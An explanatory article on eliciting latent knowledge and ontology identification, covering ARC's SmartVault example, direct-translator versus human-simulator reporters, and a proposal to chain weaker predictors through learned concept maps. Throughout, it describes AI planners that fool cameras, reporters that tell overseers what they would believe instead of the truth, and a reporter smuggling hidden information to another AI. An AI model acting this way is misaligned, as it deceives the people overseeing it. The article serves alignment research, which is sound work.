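# Replacing the human with a weaker AI predictor when translating a stronger AI's concepts

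## Translating an AI's model of the world into human concepts

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of one model of the world correspond to the concepts of another. An ontology here is the set of concepts or variables that a person or machine uses to represent the world. A neural network that forecasts video may compute with quantities that match none of the concepts people use, such as rooms, cats and thieves. This matters for AI safety because a machine that forecasts well may hold information that people need but can't access. One proposed simplification replaces the person with a weaker AI model whose concepts people already trust, so the correspondence is between two machines. The vocabulary of this proposal and most of the concerns about it come from the version with a person.

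The standard account of that version is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to report what it knows about events that no sensor shows. When ARC published the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

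### The SmartVault

The report's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its camera and many other sensors and actuators work together in ways too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model trained to forecast future observations. Given the camera's video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, the predictor predicts the video the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video this second model scores highest.

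The score depends only on the video. If a sequence of actions lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing copy or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the predicted video looks perfect, and the sequence scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. Sensor tampering means any event that makes observations look normal when the facts behind them are not. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but do not want to depend on them. A system that searches over sophisticated enough plans may find one that fools every camera, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an arms race with that AI.

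Another source of information about the theft is the predictor's internal state, meaning the activations or latent variables it computes before it outputs any video. Suppose the thief hangs a screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip, and the bare pedestal behind it, must have computed something about the screen along the way, and the result is in its internal state. In this sense, ARC writes that the predictor "knows" about the theft. ARC's report doesn't formally define knowledge. It gives only informal signs of it, such as a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves the forecasts by doing so.

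ARC proposes adding a reporter, a trained component that reads the internal state and answers human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With a reliable reporter, the people rating a predicted video could reject any plan for which the answer is "no", even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

A reporter is trained on answers that people can supply only when they are sure what happened. The obvious way to get such cases is to let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and when it tampers with the camera, it does so blatantly. Engineers train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard ones.

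To see how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows that mark which variables depend on which. Given the values of the observed variables, one can calculate probabilities for all the others. The person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it. Two quite different reporters could connect these nets.

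ARC distinguishes two ways of answering questions from the predictor's state. The direct translator goes through the predictor's variables, finds the point where the diamond is, checks which of the person's categories covers that point, and answers accordingly. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the state, runs the person's own reasoning on them, and outputs what the person would conclude. When someone has tampered with the camera undetectably, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. A search that relies on the human simulator therefore again favours any plan that fools the camera.

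The direct translator and the human simulator behave identically in training, because the person's conclusion is correct in every training case. They therefore have the same loss, the error score that training minimises, so the data doesn't determine which one training produces. That depends on factors such as which is simpler for a network to represent and any penalties engineers add against the human simulator. If some labels are mistaken, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the person's mistakes, which gives it a lower loss than the direct translator.

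Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this informal argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally, by the standard used in training, under every change in its environment. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The result doesn't rule out methods that choose between agents by looking inside them. Friedl and colleagues also make the developers' task easier than ARC's by assuming that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, so nobody has to translate anything. The problem of the two reporters arises even under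 this assumption, and a mismatch of concepts is a further difficulty.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the distinction beyond vaults and video to language models, whose outputs may fit what an evaluator can observe while their internal features track the truth.

### Where the term comes from

"Ontology identification" is older than the ARC report, which credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with an early interest in the problem. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained it in the essay *ontology identification* using a different example about diamonds. In his example, programmers with unlimited computing power try to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since a diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program learns about its surroundings by considering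 every possible computer program that could predict its webcam feed. The programmers can interpret a successful candidate's output because it has to match the webcam's format. The candidate presumably also contains some representation of the outside world, but there is no general rule for counting diamonds from its inner workings. Rewarding the program for pictures of diamonds instead would lead it to take over its own webcam.

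Fixing the representation in advance fails too. If the programmers force the machine to describe everything as indivisible atoms, and the universe turns out to consist of nuclei and quantum fields, the machine can't find the carbon atoms its goal refers to.

Christiano and colleagues use the term for a somewhat narrower case, in which the learned model does inference in some unfamiliar probabilistic model and the main challenge is working out how that model corresponds to the human one. The AI's model might be finer-grained than the human's, describing atoms instead of solid objects. It might also be coarser, forecasting society from regularities in how ideas spread without ever representing an individual person. They worry most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description, and they point to the many computations inside large language models that nobody can interpret. They were unsure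 how much of the whole problem this accounts for, and thought both 50% and 5% of the remaining difficulty were possible.

### Christiano's two maps

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had formalized the problem, which made the difference between the two reporters exact. The human's model has a set S of possible states of the world (strictly, whole histories), a prior P that assigns each state a probability, and an observation function O that maps each state to what the camera would show. A person who sees a video v updates the prior to P(s | O(s) = v), the probability of each state s given the video. The AI's model has its own states S′, prior P′ and observation function O′, and shares only the videos with the human's model.

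The intended map, c, goes straight from S′ to S. It takes a state as the AI represents it and returns the same state of affairs in human terms. The indirect map, c\*, goes by way of the camera:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The human simulator takes the AI's state s′, works out what the camera would show, and predicts what a person would believe on seeing it (c\*). It answers questions from c\*, while the direct translator answers them from c.

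In Christiano's test case, a camera watches a room that may contain a cat. To illustrate with invented numbers, a person's prior gives a probability of 0.2 to a real cat in view of a working camera and 0.799 to an empty room. It gives a further 0.0009 to an empty room with a hacked camera that shows a flickering video of a cat, and 0.0001 to an empty room with a hacked camera that shows a flawless one. Only a real cat or a flawless fake produces a clear video of a cat, so a person who sees such a video believes the cat is real with probability 0.2 / 0.2001, or about 99.95%.

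| State in the AI's model | What the camera shows | c returns | c\* returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cat | Clear video of a cat | Real cat | Real cat (99.95%) |
| Empty room, flickering fake | Flickering video of a cat | Empty room, flickering fake | Empty room, flickering fake |
| Empty room, flawless fake | Clear video of a cat | Empty room, flawless fake | Real cat (99.95%) |

Real cats and flickering fakes are the cases that people can label with confidence, and the maps give the same answer to "Is there a cat in the room?" in those cases. They differ on the flawless fake. The AI's model and the human's model each have a separate state for it, so c can map one to the other. The map c\* loses this information only because it passes everything through the video.

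The notation does not define c. Intuitively, both models predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, and c joins those two correspondences. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify precisely what such a translation should do, or even why one should expect it to exist. They rely on examples where the right translation is obvious.

### Plain questions only

Even the intended map loses information. If the AI's model tracks bacteria and the human's model has only the concept "sick", c can convey that Alice is sick but not what caused it. ARC accepts this loss. Its "narrow elicitation" requires correct answers only to questions that already mean something to the person, and only where anyone who understood the events would find the answer unambiguous. For example, whether the diamond is in the room has an unambiguous answer if a thief has swapped it for a copy, but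 not if someone has replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years.

An AI that models the world as constantly changing physical fields may have no variable for "the same chair as a minute ago", but it should still answer "yes" when asked whether an ordinary chair in an ordinary room is the same one. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, then "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false under any theory of identity. ARC wants the reporter to distinguish these two cases but does not require it to describe the swap.

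The restriction to plain questions is partly a matter of method, because the training strategies in the 2021 report already fail on these, so there is little point in arguing over borderline ones. Christiano and colleagues also think there is a good chance that plain questions are enough for safety. They argue that if an AI keeps people safe and free to think, their wiser future selves can answer the hard questions about what is worth wanting. This second argument is weaker, because they also describe a ten-second advertisement that looks harmless but leads its viewer to decide five years later that paperclips are wonderful. Every event along the way looks ordinary, so no plain question exposes the manipulation. They suggest comparing the viewer with possible versions of the same person who saw other advertisements, but this remedy is a sketch with many open problems.

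### Why ARC plans for the worst case

ARC tests ideas with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible predictor for which that training would produce a bad reporter, one that gives a plainly wrong answer even though the predictor has the information to do better. Unless the builder can show that the case is incoherent, ARC rejects the proposal, however unlikely the case is.

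Christiano defended the same rule for alignment research in general in *My research methodology* (2021). He argued that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, and that experiments on today's models may not reveal this in advance. Simple imaginary cases are also much quicker to work through than experiments, but they have to be consistent. Christiano dropped a case in which an AI simulates the world atom by atom, because the computer running the simulation would have to appear inside it. He kept a version that posed the same alignment difficulty, in which the AI's model is merely lower-level than the human one, or alien to it.

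A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would. In 2021, Christiano gave roughly even odds that a worst-case solution exists. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about coming back to lead the organisation, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC's current plan is to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, as a backup in case that happens.

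### What people can supply as training data

Suppose that a good map c exists. The ideal data for learning it would pair the predictor's internal state in each situation with the state of the human's model in the same situation. The predictor's state is stored as numbers, but the only way to find out the state of the human's model is to show a person the video and ask them about the diamond. Every label therefore depends on what the person inferred from observations, and that inference is the step that defines c\*.

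Christiano and colleagues look for labels that go beyond what an onlooker can see. A person could operate the vault, plan a deception and label the result using their knowledge of the plan. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible using only human concepts would also match those labels, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, though training a network to predict something may be far easier than producing an explanation that people can follow. People might even adopt the predictor's own model, but if that model has no variable for "diamond", they could forecast the video very well and still be unable to say what happened to the diamond.

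Labelling errors further reduce the supply of useful training examples. If a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn honest answers, the error rate has to stay well below one in 10,000, or the reporter starts to do better in training by imitating the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues regard this as manageable. They would penalise an answer only where a person is confident that it is wrong, and train an AI critic to point out ways the person might be mistaken. Both measures produce cleaner labels by discarding doubtful cases, but the remaining examples come mostly from situations that people understand completely, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.

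## The proposal: put a weaker predictor in the human's place

If a weaker predictor took the person's place, engineers would not need human answers to find out the state on the receiving side. They could record the weak predictor's state on every input, pair it with the strong predictor's, and train a map from one to the other. The clearest known version of this idea is a reader's comment on the results of ARC's early 2022 contest.

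### A comment on the prize results

The contest offered prizes for ways to train a truthful reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the 197 entries into families and gives counterexamples to them. One family trains a series of human reporters for more and more powerful predictors. The reader suggested a variation that needs a human reporter only for the weakest predictor:

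1. Engineers train predictors M₁, M₂ and so on up to Mₙ, each somewhat more powerful than the one before.
2. For each neighbouring pair, they train a function that takes the activations of the stronger predictor and outputs those of the weaker one. Each activation of the weaker predictor counts as a question for the function to answer.
3. For M₁ alone, they train a reporter that answers people's questions.

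To find out whether the diamond is still in the vault, an engineer runs Mₙ, uses the functions one after another to translate its internal state into the form of an M₁ state, and gives the result to M₁'s reporter. The weaker predictors don't have to run at this point. Each predictor in the chain is called a rung, each function between neighbours is a concept map, and M₁'s reporter is the base reporter.

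The reader saw that a concept map might learn to simulate the weaker predictor, just as a reporter might learn to simulate a person. The reader still thought this would be an improvement, because each predictor in the chain is only a little less complicated than the next. The reader also suggested combining the chain with whatever penalties people devise for reporters.

The largest group of prize-winning entries also relied on another AI. They proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help this AI, which usually tries to guess the predictor's activations from them. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that passes hidden information to this AI. It could do so through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. This is much harder with a concept map, because the weaker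 predictor supplies a target value for every activation. But where the weaker predictor is wrong, its targets are wrong too, and training penalises a map that gives the right values.

### Three claims

The case for the chain depends on three claims, which use the following notation. For a plain question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", Aₖ(z) is the answer that a direct translator would give from state z of predictor Mₖ. The concept map from Mₖ to Mₖ₋₁ is cₖ, and the base reporter is r.

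- The base claim is that people can read M₁ correctly: r(z) = A₁(z).
- The link claim is that every concept map is a faithful translation: Aₖ₋₁(cₖ(z)) = Aₖ(z). The state that comes out of the map gives the same answer as the state that went in.
- The composition claim is that these equations hold for the states that the chain actually passes down, as well as for the states that each predictor reaches by itself.

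With three predictors, the chain's answer from a state z of M₃ is r(c₂(c₃(z))). This equals A₁(c₂(c₃(z))) by the base claim, which equals A₂(c₃(z)) by the link claim for c₂, which equals A₃(z) by the link claim for c₃. A₃(z) is what a direct translator for M₃ would answer. The first two steps also need the composition claim, because c₂(c₃(z)) and c₃(z) are states that a map has produced. The same argument works for a chain of any length, so if all three claims hold, people can read the strongest predictor.

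The composition claim could fail even if each translator works on the states it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues imagine a break-in that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows about. Suppose that M₃ represents the transistors and M₂ doesn't, though M₂ has variables for the diamond's location and for whether the camera's picture is genuine. A faithful c₃ has to output a state of M₂ in which the picture is false and the diamond is gone. M₂ would not reach this state from the same video, because it would compute that the diamond is safe. If engineers trained c₂ only on states that M₂ reached, its training may not have included a state like this one, unless some of the training videos showed cruder tampering that M₂ could detect. The same problem arises one step further down, with the base reporter.

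Exact equality is also too much to expect. If each of ten maps changes the answer in 1% of cases, the chain can be wrong in up to 10% of them.

The base claim now covers everything in the original problem that involves people (their concepts, their labels, and the risk that the reporter simulates them), but only for the least capable predictor. The link claim covers the mismatch between ontologies, along with all the information that a stronger predictor has and a weaker one lacks. The composition claim is new, because a single reporter that translates directly from Mₙ to the human requires no composition.

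### What the substitution gains

The most obvious gain is more training data. People can reliably label only the videos they understand, whereas a weak predictor has an internal state for every video, including those in which a strong AI runs the vault by methods nobody can follow. Running the two networks on a million videos yields a million pairs of states. If M₁ has 2,000 activations in the layer that engineers choose, each video supplies 2,000 target values, whereas a person would have answered only a question or two.

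Using a predictor also removes random labelling errors. People get tired and press the wrong button, but a network with fixed weights gives the same activations each time it runs on the same input. The remaining errors are systematic, and the theorems of Friedl and colleagues show that these are more dangerous.

Engineers can also inspect and change any variable in M₁, the new target of the translation. They can't do this with the Bayes net that ARC attributes to a person, because that net is a simplifying assumption and nobody can list its variables. Suppose again that a thief hangs up a screen that later rips. Left alone, M₁ forecasts an undisturbed diamond. An engineer could write the translated state into M₁, let it finish its computation, and see what video it predicts. If the translation is faithful, M₁ might forecast the rip. The check is imperfect, because M₁ forecasts less well than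 the strong predictor and may miss the rip even when the translation is correct.

A prize-winning entry by Abram Demski proposed a similar experiment for the human version. Engineers alter the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, recompute everything that follows, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. With M₁ in the person's place, engineers can compare the new answers with what M₁ computes after the same change, so the test no longer depends on people's judgment of plausibility.

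But we can read a variable without understanding it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), recording activations is only a preliminary step towards understanding a model, and comparisons of randomly chosen neurons show that scaled-up models are no easier to interpret than the originals. This is a reason not to count on Mₙ becoming easier to interpret as it grows, but it doesn't show that people can interpret M₁.

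The reader argued that the chain has smaller gaps to cross. Christiano and colleagues give an example of why this might matter. A reporter has to give the number of people in a room, which the predictor represents in terms of low-level physics. Translation is fairly simple if the predictor works with rigid bodies, and gets progressively harder with molecules, atoms and fields. A chain could cross one of these layers at a time, with separate training data for each. ARC regards the example as unrealistic, and the wider pattern can't continue forever, since physics has only so many layers. The composed translation still contains every layer, so the chain doesn't make it shorter. The only advantage is that the whole translation doesn't have to be found at once during training.

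Small gaps may also change which map is simpler to learn. A human simulator has to contain the person's model, which stays the same size as the predictor grows, while a direct translator may become more complex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human simulator has a complexity of 100 units, and that a direct translator has a complexity of 20 units for M₁ and 500 for Mₙ. If engineers penalise complexity, training favours the direct translator for M₁ and the human simulator for Mₙ. In a chain, the alternative to a faithful map is one that contains a working copy of the next weaker predictor. If such a copy has a complexity of 400 units and a faithful map between neighbours has 50, the penalty favours the faithful map even at the top of the chain.

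The 400 is the weak point in this calculation, because Mₙ may already compute most of what Mₙ₋₁ does. A map could then reproduce Mₙ₋₁'s activations from parts of Mₙ's state without containing a full copy of Mₙ₋₁.

Small gaps between predictors also require more computation. ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computation than training the strong predictor alone. If each predictor takes ten times as much computation to train as the one below it, the weaker predictors together add about 11% to the computation needed for the strongest. If each takes only twice as much, they add nearly 100%. Engineers could avoid most of this extra computation by saving snapshots of a single network during training and using those as the weaker predictors.

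### Experiments on existing models

Researchers can try out a concept map on any two networks of different ability, so they don't need a superhuman predictor. They already train maps between the internal states of language models, though for other purposes.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) comes closest to the reader's scheme. It starts from a "Concept Atlas", a set of features that researchers have derived from one language model and labelled with their meanings. It then runs the same texts through that model and a second, uninterpreted one, and compares their activations to build a map from the second model into the atlas. The map applies the atlas's labels to the second model's features, so researchers can search those features by meaning and adjust them to steer the model's output. The atlas corresponds to M₁, and its labels correspond to the base reporter. The method needs no human labels beyond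 those already in the atlas.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) introduces a method called MATCHA and tests it on a larger scale. Two networks may perform similar computations at different depths, so MATCHA learns which of their layers correspond, and the correspondence can vary with the input. The researchers trained it on 42 pairs drawn from seven models with between one and eight billion parameters. Seven models form 42 ordered pairs, so this would cover every combination in both directions, including from larger models to smaller ones. MATCHA reconstructed the target model's activations more accurately than every method they compared it with.

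They also took a probe, a small classifier that detects hallucinations from the target model's activations, and used the map to apply it to another model. The probe worked better with MATCHA than with the rival maps on four datasets. In a chain, the base reporter would have to transfer in the same way, from the model people trained it for to a model they cannot read.

These results make it plausible that engineers can learn accurate maps between neighbouring rungs, but accuracy here means agreement with the target model's activations. A map could score perfectly on reconstruction while reproducing all the target model's mistakes. To test the link claim, researchers would need to find inputs on which the stronger model has a fact right and the weaker one has it wrong, then check which version the map produces.

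### What the proposal takes for granted

The chain can convey only what M₁'s variables can represent. Suppose M₁ has a variable for the diamond's location but none for whether the camera's picture is genuine. A faithful map can still show that the diamond is gone, but not that someone has tampered with the camera. If M₁ represents only what is visible in the picture, the map can't show that the diamond is gone either.

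Concept bottleneck models have a similar limit. They first predict a fixed list of known concepts from a network's activations, then predict the outcome from those concepts alone. *Concept frustration* (2026) reports that such a model may be less accurate than an unrestricted one when the outcome depends strongly on concepts missing from the list. In a chain, every predictor below the top one is a bottleneck of this kind. If it has no variable for something, no later map can restore it. This conflicts with the preference for a simple M₁, because the simplest predictors are the most likely to lack a concept of a deceptive camera.

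Even a variable that seems to represent the diamond may represent something else. M₁ is trained to forecast video, and a network can do much of this using visual patterns, such as the fact that a bright patch on a pedestal usually stays where it is. An activation that tracks the bright patch would match the diamond's presence in every ordinary video, but it would still detect the patch if a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. Even if every concept map translated this activation perfectly, a base reporter that treats "bright patch" as "diamond" would then give the wrong answer. The choice of M₁ therefore has to rest on evidence about what its activations represent.

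The training data is also correct only if M₁'s activations are the right answers. They are on most videos, but when a video misleads M₁, its activations reflect the mistake, and a map that matches them discards the information the chain is meant to pass on.

Finally, the chain takes the base reporter as given. Even if every concept map is faithful, the base reporter could be a human simulator that looks only at the variables for the actions and the video. The maps would then correctly transmit information about the theft to M₁'s variable for the diamond, but the reporter would ignore that variable and answer that the diamond is safe. The reporters for all the stronger predictors would inherit this error. The Alignment Research Center hopes that direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions about a sufficiently simple predictor, but somebody still has to train the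 base reporter on human answers.

### Whether the problem gets smaller

A sceptic can argue that the proposal only recreates the problem with M₁ in the human's place. Replacing the human's model with M₁ in Christiano's formula for the indirect map c\* changes only the prior and the observation function. The faithful and indirect maps still agree on every input that doesn't mislead M₁.

ARC made a related objection to entries that proposed training reporters in simulated worlds, where the programmers know the truth. Realistic simulations are very hard to build by hand. ARC argued that if engineers used machine learning to build them, it would be hard to elicit what the simulators had learned. M₁ is also a learned model that supplies training labels, so people have to find out what it represents before they can interpret its labels. On this view, the proposal replaces one unsolved problem with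 the same problem at every link between models, and people still have to translate the weakest model's concepts into their own.

The best reply is that proof by induction uses the same strategy. Mathematicians prove the simplest case and then prove that each case follows from the one before. This does more than move the problem, because both parts can be much easier than the original. Here the simplest case is a small predictor, for which direct translation is most likely to take little computation. Each later step translates between two networks that engineers can record, alter and rerun as often as they like. Researchers can also use existing pairs of models to measure how often this step fails, whereas in the human version they have no record of the person's side of the translation.

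The conclusion follows from the three claims, and the reply also gives a good reason to do the research on pairs of machines. But the induction works only if its step holds every time, and the easier data doesn't establish the step, because more pairs of states bring more examples of M₁'s mistakes along with its correct answers. The sceptic and the defender therefore disagree mainly about the effect of the distance between predictors. If faithful translation becomes easier than reproducing the weaker predictor's computation once two predictors are close enough, the chain makes the problem smaller. If reproduction is easier at every distance, shorter steps only add places where information about the theft can be lost.

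## Choosing a weak predictor and checking that its concepts can be trusted

However close together the predictors are, the chain ends at M₁, and people have to interpret M₁ themselves. Engineers can choose M₁ to be a small model or an early training snapshot, a model that predicts through concepts people have named, a network that imitates human judgement, or a model trained in a simulator whose programmers know what is true in it. People would have a different reason to trust each of these.

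### Three kinds of trust

Suppose M₁ has a variable that seems to represent whether the diamond is on the pedestal. Trusting this variable could mean believing any of the following:

- **Meaning:** the variable represents the diamond, and not something that usually accompanies it, such as a bright patch in the picture.
- **Application:** M₁ sets the variable correctly in the situations that people can check.
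- **Reach:** the variable is still reliable in situations that only a stronger model understands.

A concept can have the right meaning and be applied correctly in every test, yet still fail in situations the predictor can't model. Suppose that when engineers set the variable to "gone", M₁ forecasts that a guard who opens the vault next morning will find an empty pedestal. This suggests that the variable has the right meaning. The engineers then stage 10,000 trials with known outcomes, including some with cut cables or photographs held over the lens, and M₁ sets the variable correctly every time. Later, a strong AI carries out the transistor attack that Christiano and colleagues imagine. M₁ has no concept of the physics behind the attack, and the actions look harmless, so the variable stays at "present" after the diamond is gone.

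The chain can work even if M₁ gets this case wrong unaided, but the composition claim holds only if the variable keeps its meaning when a concept map sets it to "gone". Even if it does, the strong predictor may have nothing that corresponds to the variable.

### A small or early model

The case for a small M₁ rests on ARC's argument about simplicity. A direct translator needs one rule for each human concept, such as "the diamond is in the room if the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal". A human simulator needs the person's whole model (including how every concept relates to the others), a procedure for reasoning with it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor's state. Only the translation rules get longer as the predictor grows, so the direct translator should be the simpler reporter if the predictor is small enough. Ordinary training methods such as weight decay, which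 keeps a network's parameters small, might then find the direct translator.

The argument applies to speed as well as size. A human simulator must reason through the person's model to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look up an answer the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues also suggest training a separate reporter for a single question. The translator then needs only a few rules, but the simulator still needs most of the person's model.

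This argument has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows how small the predictor must be, and Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translation is already complex for existing neural networks. Second, the argument compares the translator with a simulator that contains a complete human model, but a reporter may not need such a model to pass training. If all the training videos are easy, the rule "say yes if there is a bright patch on the pedestal" may fit every answer, and it is simpler than both the translator and the simulator. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar doubt about speed, since the training questions may never require a simulator to do much reasoning. Using a small predictor makes the second weakness worse if engineers also keep its training videos simple.

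The predictor can also be too small, because the smallest ones may have no variable for the diamond. Engineers want a model large enough to have the concept and small enough for translation to be the easiest way to answer.

To check whether a candidate meets both conditions, the engineers could train reporters of increasing size on its internal state and note the smallest one that fits people's answers. They could then do the same with networks given only the actions and the video. If the reporter needs far fewer parameters than these networks, it is probably using information about the vault that M₁ has already computed. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence that the reporter is a translator, because a human simulator could also save parameters by reusing M₁'s processing of the video. The engineers would therefore also need to test the smallest reporter on staged thefts that fool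 an onlooker but not the staff who planned them. Correct answers about these thefts would be much better evidence that M₁ is simple enough than a low parameter count.

### A model that predicts through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model seems trustworthy by design because its final prediction depends only on a list of human-named concepts. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan built such models from image classifiers. They extracted candidate concepts from each classifier's activations and showed a language model, GPT-4.1, ten images that strongly activated each candidate and ten that did not. GPT-4.1 named the concept, then labelled about 1,000 images by whether they contained it. The researchers trained a layer to predict these labels and a linear classifier to choose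 the final answer from that layer's output.

They limited the models so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of a decision. The table compares their accuracy with that of the original classifiers and of the best earlier bottleneck model under the same limit.

| Task | Original classifier | New bottleneck model | Best earlier bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
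| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Using named concepts lowers accuracy by three to seven percentage points. But these models classify still images, and a vault predictor would also need named concepts for how things move and change, which could lower accuracy further.

The larger problem is leakage, where a concept's activation carries information beyond what its name describes. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an earlier bird classifier with random words, and the modified classifier was nearly as accurate as the original using only one or two words per prediction. The earlier method looked for each concept only in images of the species it belonged to, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning the species. When they labelled every concept across all images, accuracy fell, and real concepts did slightly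 better than random words only when the model was limited to a few of them.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how meaningless concepts can work so well. Suppose a network has 2,000 activations, but they vary in only 50 independent ways. Fifty random mixtures of the activations then give fifty equations in fifty unknowns, and the final classifier can solve them to recover the original activations. If the activations are a = Uz, where z has m entries, and the random concepts are c = σ(Pa), where σ is a reversible function, then

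a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. This works as long as there are at least m concepts. The classifier can then ignore what the concepts are supposed to mean and decide exactly as the unrestricted model would.

A limit on the number of concepts per decision reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. In *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (MIT News, 2026), De Santis warned that a model trained for performance may use concepts its makers are unaware of. De Santis and colleagues also note that only the last step is interpretable, because the step from activations to concepts is still a black box. People using a bottleneck model therefore know which variable is supposed to represent "diamond", which is an advantage over an ordinary network, but they still have to check that it does.

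### A network that imitates human judgement

If M₁ imitated a person, its conclusions would at least be about things people care about. But it would forecast no better than the person, and anything that fooled the person would also fool it. Agreement with people's conclusions also would not show that its internal variables match their concepts.

Turner's *ELK Proposal* shows how a stronger AI might use a stand-in of this kind. Turner assumes that engineers have a perfect simulation of the person who labels the training data. They freeze this human imitator and insert it into the middle of the predictor's computation. If it gets a third of the available time, a forecast goes as follows:

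1. The AI computes for the first third.
2. An encoder translates the AI's state into the imitator's variables, and the imitator reasons for the second third.
3. A decoder translates the result back, and the AI finishes the forecast.
4. The encoder translates the AI's final state into the imitator's variables, where a reporter reads off the answer to a question such as "Is the diamond safe?"

Training rewards accurate forecasts as well as correct answers. Turner hoped that the imitator would contribute most to the forecast when it received true information in terms a person understands, so the encoder would have to learn a faithful translation.

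This defeats the plain human simulator, because an encoder that worked out what the person would believe and wrote that into the imitator would waste the imitator's share of the time and make the forecasts worse. But an encoder might still translate faithfully in the middle of the computation and simulate the person at the end. Turner proposes varying the time and length of the handover at random during training, so that the two uses look alike.

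Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a counterexample that Turner accepts. The encoder could compute what extra, imaginary cameras in the vault would show and give the imitator those pictures. In training, the pictures would show the imitator everything it needs, so its reasoning would help the forecast about as much as it would after a faithful translation. But a clever enough theft would fool the imaginary cameras too, and the imitator would conclude that the diamond was safe even though the AI's state contained information about the theft.

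Other counterexamples don't use the imitator's understanding. A reader of the proposal suggested that training might use the imitator as a "reservoir", a fixed network whose computations are useful regardless of what they mean to a person. The Alignment Research Center's contest results describe a similar trick, in which the predictor could present the imitator with a fictional room where a computer is running a calculation the predictor needs. The imitator would do the calculation while trying to work out what happens next. Turner put a 90% probability on every simple design failing on at least one counterexample.

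A chain with a human imitator as M₁ would avoid the reservoir problem, because its concept maps have to match M₁'s activations and aren't rewarded for making M₁ do useful work. But one of Turner's doubts applies to any weak predictor. Turner asked whether the scheme would fail if the simulated human were much less intelligent than average. If so, it would be odd for the scheme to start working at some level of intelligence between a dull human and a clever one.

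### A model trained in a simulator

In a simulated vault, the programmers know where the diamond is even when the camera shows something else. So they can label cases that people couldn't label in a real vault, including deceptions that would fool any observer, without relying on human inference.

ARC's main objection to training in simulation is that the resulting predictor would be much worse than one trained on the real world. This matters less for M₁, because only the top predictor in the chain has to forecast well. The other objection still applies. If engineers train M₁ on both simulated and real videos, a reporter might translate directly in the simulated vault but simulate a person in the real one. Schmalwasser and colleagues identify a related failure in bottleneck models that learn their concepts from a separate set of labelled images. Even if a concept is defined the same way in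 both sets, a rule learned from one set can give wrong answers on the other when the examples look different.

A small model trained partly in simulation and partly on real videos is probably the best of these options, because the simplicity argument applies to it and it can learn from labels that people cannot supply. Named concepts could be added to it, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. Any of these options would still need testing.

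### Agreement with people

The easiest check is to compare M₁'s variable with what people know in cases they can verify. If the variable is correct in all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of the same kind is below about 0.3%. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of cases, and a variable for a bright patch could pass as easily as a variable for the diamond, so the check is useful mainly for rejecting bad candidates. Friedl and colleagues found a similar weakness in training methods that rely only on behaviour.

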